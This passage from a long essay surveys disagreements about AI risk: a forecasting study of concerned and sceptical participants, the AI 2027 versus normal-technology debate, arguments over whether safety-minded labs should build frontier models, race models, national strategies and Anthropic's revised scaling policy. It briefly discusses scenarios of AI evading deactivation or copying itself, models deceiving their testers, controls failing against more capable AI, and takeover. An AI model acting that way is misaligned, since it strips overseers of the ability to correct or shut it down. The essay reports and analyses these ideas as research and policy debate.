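Most of the expected convergence on the METR question came from the possibility that the answer would be no. If years passed and nobody found these abilities, the concerned group would worry slightly less. Finding them would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but sceptics thought this very unlikely, so it added little to the expected convergence. Concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that powerful AI was closer, while others thought it would be reassuring because it would mean the tests worked and might push governments to act.

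Another fairly good crux, close to the old argument about hard takeoff, was whether the computing power needed for the best performance in some major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups thought such a drop would be a sign that AI had learned to improve itself, and nearly everyone agreed that it would be bad news. The median concerned participant gave it about a 15% chance, and the median sceptic 2%.

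World output was a much worse test. FRI asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which is a little slower than the growth in Christiano's "slow" takeoff. The groups' answers didn't overlap, with medians of 43% and 2%. But ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as evidence that dangerous AI was coming, others as evidence that people could control very powerful AI. Resolving the disagreement about growth might therefore not help anyone decide how worried to be.

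Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. These people were the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah for the concerned group, and superforecasters for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants assumed their peers would change their minds only in response to important new evidence. The sceptic called Gus said something similar about the alignment researchers. They hadn't convinced Gus so far, so whether Gus should follow them would depend on *why* they changed their minds.

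The question about alignment researchers would probably move the two groups' forecasts further apart. The researchers most likely won't become less worried, in which case the concerned group's forecasts would rise and most sceptics' forecasts would stay the same.

The study's question about a pause comes closest to the strategic disputes of 2023. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 9% if an international pause happened and nearly 22% if it didn't. Most participants seem to have imagined everything else that would probably be true in a world with such a pause, including governments that took the danger seriously, so the figures don't show that they thought the pause itself would more than halve the risk. To learn how much they thought a pause itself would reduce the risk, FRI would have had to ask them to hold the rest of the world fixed.

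The concerned group thought a law requiring testing was very likely and the sceptics thought it unlikely, but this disagreement was not a crux. The median person in each group would not have changed their forecast of the danger from AI whether or not the law passed.

### The next thousand years

The groups agreed more when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. FRI counted extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, whether misaligned AI or people misusing AI caused them.

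| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

Over the thousand years, the median chance of a severe outcome was therefore 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. These totals understate the disagreement, because before 2100 nearly all of the sceptics' probability was on outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse in well-being caused by misuse. Their median chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by then was 0.02%, compared with 12% in the concerned group. In the same survey, the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said never.

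Both groups expected AI to do nearly all cognitive work better than people by 2100, so the sceptics had to explain what would happen in the centuries after that. They argued that some important tasks would still need humans and that robots would improve more slowly than software. The median sceptic gave about a 20% chance that people would build such AI by 2100 but not widely deploy it, compared with a median of 4% in the concerned group.

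The skeptics also doubted that AI would want to kill everyone. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%. Blake compared it to people hunting down every cockroach on Earth, which he thought no one would bother to do. Concerned participants replied that almost any goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources and prevent interference, so it might destroy humanity without hating anyone.

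One concerned participant, Stella, thought a strong sceptical argument was that if AI advances smoothly, even a superintelligent system will face many others nearly as capable, with their own reasons to stop it from hacking into military computers or overturning the economy. This argument is close to Hanson's from 2008, and it gives a reason to expect lower risk even if AI becomes very capable.

The dates matter for strategy because someone who expects AI to take over the future in 2045 has little time to learn from mistakes, while someone who expects this in 2450 can leave most of the work to later generations. The difference in probability may matter less. Several sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and Gus called 1% "a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity, so the probability that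 divided the two groups was not a crux for that person's view of policy.

### Different starting points

The fourth explanation was that the groups disagreed about much more than AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, so the rapid end of humanity would need a lot of explaining. The concerned group tended to start from what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Humans wiped out large mammals on most continents, and this group thought the outlook for people would be similarly grim once AI was much more capable than them. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

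Readers of the EA Forum summary disputed the last point. One asked whether concerned people trust long arguments in general or only this one, in which case it might be special pleading. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because a sceptic can point out that AI has never caused extinction, while someone who expects a break with the past needs several steps to explain how it would happen.

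A third reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. The reader also said that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, since if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. This suspicion is reasonable, but FRI didn't test it. The study also can't separate worldview from profession, because nearly all the sceptics were professional-standard forecasters and nearly all the concerned participants worked on AI or related research.

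FRI also noticed possible differences in personality. Sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more email, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. The participants didn't take a personality test, and sceptics also had extra reading, so these are only ideas for later research.

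### What the design could not show

Each group had 11 people, so one or two different recruits could have changed many of the rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues found that only a few of the top questions, including the METR question, kept their places once they allowed for chance. But even the answer to the METR question would move some pairs further apart, depending on whether the concerned member found successful tests alarming or reassuring.

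Selection is a more serious obstacle to generalising. FRI chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the study leaves out everyone who puts the risk at around 5%, and its medians don't represent experts or forecasters as a whole. FRI began its search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. This helped answer the complaint that the tournament had lacked people who could argue well for AI risk, but it probably also favoured one school of thought.

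The 2030 deadline made large expected updates almost impossible for the sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% today can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because that alone would put today's forecast above 0.1%. A small expected update can still include a large reaction to an unlikely event. If AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. This event scores badly as a crux because sceptics gave it only about a 0.25% chance, but it matters a lot to someone planning how to respond to a warning shot.

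The concerned group's answers about these incidents depended heavily on how FRI asked. The median risk after two such incidents was 37% in the ten-minute version but 17% in the longer one, which is below the group's starting forecast. The wording may have differed slightly between versions, but people who disagree about whether warning shots help should probably not rely on quick answers to that question.

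FRI also asked about each crux separately, so it had no data on combinations. Most of the possible events are related. For example, AI is more likely to write and deploy its own software in a world where METR finds dangerous abilities. Five cruxes that would each close 5% of the gap could together close much more or much less than 25% of it. This is the problem of partial cruxes that CFAR described.

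Even the best question was open to interpretation. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post asked what would count as an AI evading deactivation. The AI might only have to start new copies of itself when someone shut one down, or it might have to break into secure computing clusters, a task that would take a team of human engineers. If the two sides imagine different abilities, their probabilities for "yes" may refer to different events.

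### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two widely read publications described very different futures. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others told a story in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would transform society gradually, as electricity and the internet had done.

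That July, authors from both sides attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. They tried to find near-term events they strongly disagreed about and were surprised when they couldn't. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a joint statement with them. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

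Much of the agreement depends on the definition of *strong AGI*, which the authors use to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will behave roughly like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They also expect the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with most people still employed and AI unable to discover new science independently.

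They also agreed that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system could match or beat human experts on almost every existing benchmark, including all three versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

Rapid gains on benchmarks can't show which side is right, since both thought them possible. The two sides disagree about what the scores mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think high scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do a job. *AI 2027* accepts a gap between scores and job performance but considers it smaller, and it treats some tests of AI research as important evidence of how close automation is.

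The joint statement also includes several policies that make sense in either future. Developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors examine their systems, governments should hire people who understand AI, and AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. The authors agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, although only one side expects AI to improve that fast.

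The statement recommends neither a pause nor a race, the strategies that depend most on how soon strong AGI will arrive. When it appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. All three had moved later since April. Kapoor and Narayanan expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. They doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would need long experience in the real world, which would limit how quickly it could improve.

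This disagreement affects what each side wants from safety work. Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment is useful but expect other forms of control to help manage AI. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail against AI that is much more capable than people, which makes alignment essential. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that society can give "speculative" risks a low priority.

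The two sides were clearer about what would prove the normal-technology view wrong than about when anyone would know. In Asterisk, they agreed that strong AGI within a decade would mean the view had failed or was no longer useful. Kapoor and Narayanan had also conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. But if *AI 2027* is right, that evidence may arrive with little time left to use it. When a reader asked what observation in the next two or three years would move each side most, the two sides had no agreed answer, though they said they were working together on measurements that might distinguish the two futures earlier.

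According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That milestone is much nearer than strong AGI, and ordinary users could check whether it had been reached. They would still have to agree on how often an assistant can make mistakes and still count as working.

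## Since 2021: Whether safety-minded developers should build frontier models

In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, left to found Anthropic and said they would put safety first. The company trains the Claude models and sells access to them, competing with OpenAI and Google. People who share its founders' fears about advanced AI disagree about whether Anthropic makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

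### The case for building

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the founders' reasons. In the mid-2010s some of them noticed that larger models were consistently better. Several later worked out *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and size. They expected the computing power used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, and thought the public evidence supported a greater than 10% chance of roughly human-level AI within a decade.

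If frontier AI will be built whoever takes part, a careful developer that stays out loses its influence and prevents nothing. Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet" along these lines. Kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quoted that passage to attack it, and was more worried that the rich and powerful would monopolise AI, which is close to what Altman feared in 2015.

Anthropic's more distinctive claim is that safety research needs the strongest models. The most serious problems, such as a model that deceives the people testing it, may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects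 that convincing evidence of this can come only from work on them.

Outsiders who can only send questions to a finished model can't do much of this work, because they can't look inside the network or retrain it. That is a good reason for safety researchers to work at the companies that train the models, but a weaker reason for those companies to sell them. Anthropic didn't sell its models at first. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for research, and released it only once the best public models had nearly caught up. But somebody has to pay for each larger model, so it is hard to keep doing the research without customers or investors.

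The third part of the case is influence over rivals. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a successful company's precautions put pressure on other companies to copy them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies similar to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy soon after it appeared in 2023. Anthropic was not solely responsible for this, because the British government had also asked the leading companies to describe such policies before its summit.

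### A strategy for each scenario

Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard alignment might be, and what it would do in each, without claiming to know which was true. Few other developers have done this as directly.

| Scenario | What is true | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already nearly good enough | Bring the benefits sooner, and help governments with misuse and shifts in power |
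| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI that is broadly more capable than people | Prove this and raise the alarm, so that the world stops |

Anthropic thought its research would matter most in the intermediate scenario. In a "near-pessimistic" one, it might support halting progress while safety research continued.

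The case for Anthropic therefore depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in the intermediate scenario. Suppose also that it raises the chance by 5 points in the pessimistic one, because faster progress leaves less time to organise a halt, and that the company makes no difference in the optimistic one. Anthropic then does more good than harm only if the intermediate scenario is more than half as likely as the pessimistic one. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible will give the intermediate scenario almost no probability and want the company to close. But someone who expects Anthropic's warnings to persuade the world might think it helps in the pessimistic scenario too.

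Anthropic gave no probabilities, so readers can't do this calculation with its own numbers. Amodei has said elsewhere that the chance of things going wrong is perhaps 10% or 20%. Anthropic also admits that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, because a model that passes very hard safety tests may be safe or may only appear to be. It hopes that *interpretability*, working out what a neural network is computing, will distinguish the two, and calls this "a big, risky bet".

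Anthropic also says that everyone should act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true until there is enough evidence against it. This conflicts with training ever larger models unless any evidence for that scenario would appear while there is still time to stop.

### Altman's safest quadrant

Sam Altman made a different case for building quickly in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He argued that the company should release successively stronger systems so that people, institutions and governments could adapt while the stakes were low. He wrote that AGI might come soon or late, and that the takeoff after it might be slow or fast. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, quotes him as calling AGI coming soon with a slow takeoff the "safest quadrant" of these four combinations.

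Altman thought short timelines would make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang, and that a slow takeoff would give people time to learn from experience. His preference for short timelines with a slow takeoff makes sense only if starting early makes the takeoff slower. Yudkowsky expects the last step to be abrupt whatever comes before it, so on his view starting early just wastes time.

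One LessWrong reader called this the biggest crux in the essay. The reader half accepted that short timelines could help coordination, but only if developers were seriously trying to coordinate, and thought ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. Another reader noticed that Altman later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing. More chips mean a larger overhang, so anyone who wanted short timelines to avoid an overhang should have opposed this. A third pointed out that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 partly to avoid speeding up its rivals, which doesn't fit a preference for short timelines either. The quadrant seems to have had little influence on what OpenAI did.

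OpenAI has kept to gradual release more consistently. In 2017 Sutskever imagined "waking up to AGI" after one overnight experiment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later came to expect steady, incremental progress and wanted to learn about safety from the systems it already had. In this case, OpenAI's strategy changed along with its view of how AGI would arrive.

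### The case against

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander (2023) compared Altman's essay to a statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He argued that even harmless chatbots do damage because they "burn timeline", bringing forward the date by which researchers must solve alignment. Over about a year, the forecast date for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from about 2043 to 2031. That left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted.

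He hadn't asked OpenAI for its reasons, so he reconstructed the best arguments he had heard for continuing:

- *The race.* Careful developers have a lead, say two years, that they can spend only once. A year of safety research on nearly dangerous models is worth more than a year on weak ones, so they should keep going now and slow down later.
- *Computing power.* If researchers find the best algorithms early, further progress will depend on giant computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. An AI slightly smarter than people then couldn't quickly become much smarter.
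- *The fire alarm.* Faster progress now may lengthen the time between the first frightening accident and the truly dangerous systems, giving governments longer to respond.

All three are arguments for giving up time now to gain time later. If OpenAI had caused the whole change in the Metaculus forecast and gained a two-year lead from it, it would have given up twelve early years for two late ones. That trade would be good only if a late year were worth more than six early ones.

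Alexander doubted that OpenAI would even get the two years. DeepMind had once seemed far ahead, but OpenAI caught up, and Google, Facebook and Anthropic then had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. Alignment researchers told him they already had more than enough to study in existing models. The plan also depends on companies using their lead for safety when using it for products would be most profitable, and he didn't trust them to choose safety.

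Some critics make a harsher argument about Anthropic's founders, starting with their work at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that made GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his future co-founders worked on GPT-3 and the scaling laws. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, while some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, when a few dozen chips counted as a lot.

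OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3, apparently against Amodei's wishes, and DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models. The critics conclude that the founders, whatever they intended, had acted as accelerationists (people who speed up AI). The critics also dispute that the technology was coming anyway. Google had invented the transformer, but its executives didn't fully commit to very large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them, and Chinese companies also waited. One guess is that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI.

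This is fairly good evidence that rapid scaling wasn't inevitable in 2019, but weaker evidence against founding Anthropic. By 2021 OpenAI had already published the scaling laws and described GPT-3, so a new competitor had less to reveal. Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022, but OpenAI started the boom anyway by releasing ChatGPT that November. One company's restraint didn't prevent the race, which is consistent with Anthropic's argument. But Anthropic had also shown that it could study a large model without selling it.

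The critics who call Anthropic's founders accelerationists also tend to think that nobody will be able to keep AGI safe. If they are right, no amount of safety research could make up for the lost time. Someone who accepted the critics' entire account of GPT-3's history but thought alignment was difficult rather than impossible could still support Anthropic.

The objection about incentives applies however hard alignment is. In his reading notes on *Core views*, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that Anthropic hadn't discussed anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up. He also complained that it hadn't explained why other developers would pay attention to its safety work. A month after *Core views* appeared, TechCrunch described an Anthropic pitch to investors for a model ten times as capable as the best existing AI, which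 would cost a billion dollars over 18 months.

Anthropic's influence on the law is also hard to judge. In 2024 it opposed the original version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, partly because the bill would have let the state sue developers before any harm occurred. It mildly supported an amended version, which the governor vetoed. Anthropic's supporters can say that legislators listened to the company because it builds frontier models. Critics reply that it used this influence to weaken enforcement.

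A commenter on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* raised a more general problem, the *unilateralist's curse*. If any one of several groups can take a risky step on everyone's behalf, the group that takes it is probably the one that most overestimates the benefits. OpenAI's founders added a competitor because they distrusted the company that owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders added another because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders.

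### How an extra competitor changes the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

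Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5, while its rival has 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting safety from capability gives them scores of 0.3 and 0.4, so the less capable team wins, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the more capable team had won, the chance would have been 50%.

The teams' choices also depend on their *enmity*, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

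Armstrong and colleagues look for the safety level at which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams have µ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. They settle at a safety level of 0.5. If one team cut its level to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, so this would raise its expected payoff by about 0.005. But in the 50% of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI would be one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These cancel out, so neither team changes its level, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

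In general, teams that know nothing about capability choose *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. The table uses the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
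| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding a third team to a bitter race between two raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%, even if the newcomer wants to avoid disaster as much as the others do. Reducing enmity between the teams lowers the risk considerably. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises it, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close will cut precautions to stay ahead.

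When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead divided by the enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so disaster is 80% likely. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.4.

More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If µ is 6, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, then at an enmity of 0.5 the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

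The model leaves out the main arguments of both sides. It doesn't include timing, so it can't represent a new competitor making AI arrive sooner, which is the critics' main complaint. Teams also can't share safety research with each other, which is much of what Anthropic hopes to do. A team can always achieve complete safety by making a fixed sacrifice, so the pessimistic scenario can't occur. All the teams have the same values, so a newcomer can't be more careful by nature.

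Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator and noted that some safety work also makes a product more effective. Training on human feedback seems to be an example, since it makes models both better behaved and easier to sell. Competition would then encourage the kinds of safety that customers notice, but not precautions against a model that hides its intentions.

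### The promise to assist a rival

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage mergers, and OpenAI had promised something similar in its 2018 Charter. OpenAI said it was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough, so it planned to race unless another project met that condition.

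The promise depends on people seeing AGI coming about two years ahead. In a hard takeoff they might not, and in a close race several companies could meet the condition at once. Alexander called the clause "a great start", but asked who would decide that a rival had a better-than-even chance, what counted as AGI, and which projects were value-aligned. He wanted OpenAI to settle these questions beforehand so that nobody could change the criteria later.

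OpenAI published new principles on 26 April 2026 that don't mention its Charter's promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026) reported the omission for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. She may be right, but OpenAI hadn't clearly withdrawn the promise, since the Charter was still on its website in June.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This commitment covers more rivals than the Charter did, but it has no trigger, and OpenAI doesn't offer to give up its own project. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving out the Charter's promise to assist a rival.

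### The national race

Some people make the same argument about countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted AGI as soon as 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow about a year later and give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought that if China built superintelligence first, the result might be a totalitarian world regime that nobody could overthrow.

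Aschenbrenner (2024) also took misalignment seriously. He called controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and thought failure could easily be catastrophic during a rapid takeoff. In his chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he connected the two dangers, arguing that only a "healthy lead" would give the United States and its allies a margin for error in the most dangerous period, and that only American leadership could realistically bring about an agreement to stop superintelligence from spreading. He wanted much tighter security at AI companies because a stolen model would end the lead.

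Aschenbrenner's strategy depends on how long alignment takes. A two-year lead is plenty for the six months of final safety work in Bostrom's example. If the work takes ten years, the lead is too short, and MIRI's view that nobody wins the race looks more plausible. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis. That gave him a reason to promote the forecast, although he may have started the fund because he believed it.

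Fear of a rival government can make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction has an enmity of 1, the highest and most dangerous value they considered. They left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rivals would try to stop a country from seizing a "strategic monopoly". States can already threaten each other's AI projects, for instance with cyberattacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They said they were describing how states would probably behave and how to keep the standoff stable, not recommending attacks.

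A state has reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not it thinks alignment is solvable, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and everyone may die if it loses control. The threat of sabotage therefore doesn't require the two countries to agree about alignment, whereas a treaty to stop building superintelligence might.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence slows both sides, while each side in a race speeds up to stay ahead. It also warns that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, because the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. MAIM also depends on states noticing a project in time to sabotage it, so a hard takeoff in a secret laboratory could be over before anyone responded.

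Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" discusses several dangers, including AI that acts against its makers, individuals who use AI for mass destruction, and governments or companies that use it to seize power. He wants democracies to keep advanced chips from China and use the extra time to build more carefully. This is a more cautious version of Aschenbrenner's argument, but it still depends on the lead lasting and on a government using it for safety.

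The three national strategies partly reflect different views of which danger matters most. Aschenbrenner puts authoritarian control first and thinks a leading country can manage misalignment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about the bid for superintelligence itself, which could end in one state's dominance, a loss of control or a war to prevent either. Amodei treats misuse as a separate major danger, which gives him another reason to want careful developers to control the strongest models.

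### What could be measured

These arguments depend mostly on beliefs about how much a new developer speeds up the others, how valuable a lead is, and how hard alignment is. The available estimates are rough.

The change in the Metaculus forecast reflects both any acceleration caused by OpenAI's products and everything forecasters learned about how well scaling worked. A better test of acceleration would look at what rival companies did just after a release, such as DeepMind's decision to spend more on language models after GPT-3. But this shows only that rivals reacted. Measuring how many months a new competitor speeds up development would require an estimate of what rivals would have done without it.

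People who agree that OpenAI sped up AI progress still disagree about whether that was bad. Christiano, who worked there, later guessed that avoiding a hardware overhang had done more good than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Alexander thought OpenAI had cut the time for that research and gained nothing by it.

The value of a lead is easier to study. Alexander's examples suggest that competitors catch up within months, far short of the two years he imagined. Whether a few months is enough depends on how long the final safety work takes, which nobody can measure before the methods exist, and on whether the leader would slow down. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, which is some evidence that a developer might, though it had raised much less money by then and had no product to protect.

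Alignment is the hardest of the three to measure because, as Anthropic itself says, good test results are consistent with both the best and the worst scenario.

Neither side has said precisely what would change its mind. Anthropic comes closest among the developers. It says that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign of the pessimistic scenario, and that it would then argue for a halt. But it doesn't say how many failures would be enough, or who would judge them. OpenAI wrote that it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous release if the harms came to outweigh the benefits, but it didn't give a threshold either.

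The critics are not much more specific about what would change their minds. In 2017 Hoffman wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if his opinion changed a lot, but he named no conditions. Alexander did list conditions for accepting the case for building: the lead has to be real, late research has to be worth much more than early research, and companies and governments have to behave well at the end. One researcher told him that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

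## 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, and developers ask for joint limits

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy (RSP), which dropped the promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Nine months later Dario Amodei asked Congress to slow the whole industry and announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed a training run.

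### What version 3.0 changed

The old promise had always included an exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

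Before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will adopt the strict ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, mainly keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model is now only a recommendation.

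Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic no longer promises to show this when a model reaches the threshold, although it recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at that point.

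In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will publicly grade itself on but doesn't promise to meet. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, estimates the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company decided to continue. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they add significant risk. Anthropic must submit a report to outside reviewers only if the report covers an extremely capable model and the company has redacted much of the text.

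### The reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Stronger models also become available before such trials end.

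Its other reasons concerned what one company could achieve. Governments had moved slowly on safety and become more interested in competitiveness. Some safeguards for later models might be impossible without help. A RAND report, for example, called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

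Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs, and that he wished the first version hadn't given such a strong impression of unilateral commitment. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the required security in that time without pausing development, potentially for years.

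As models approached a threshold, staff therefore had a strong reason to argue that the models hadn't reached it. This is probably Karnofsky's best argument, because it should trouble even people who wanted Anthropic to pause. An RSP depends on honest measurement, and the old policy heavily penalized the company for measuring honestly.

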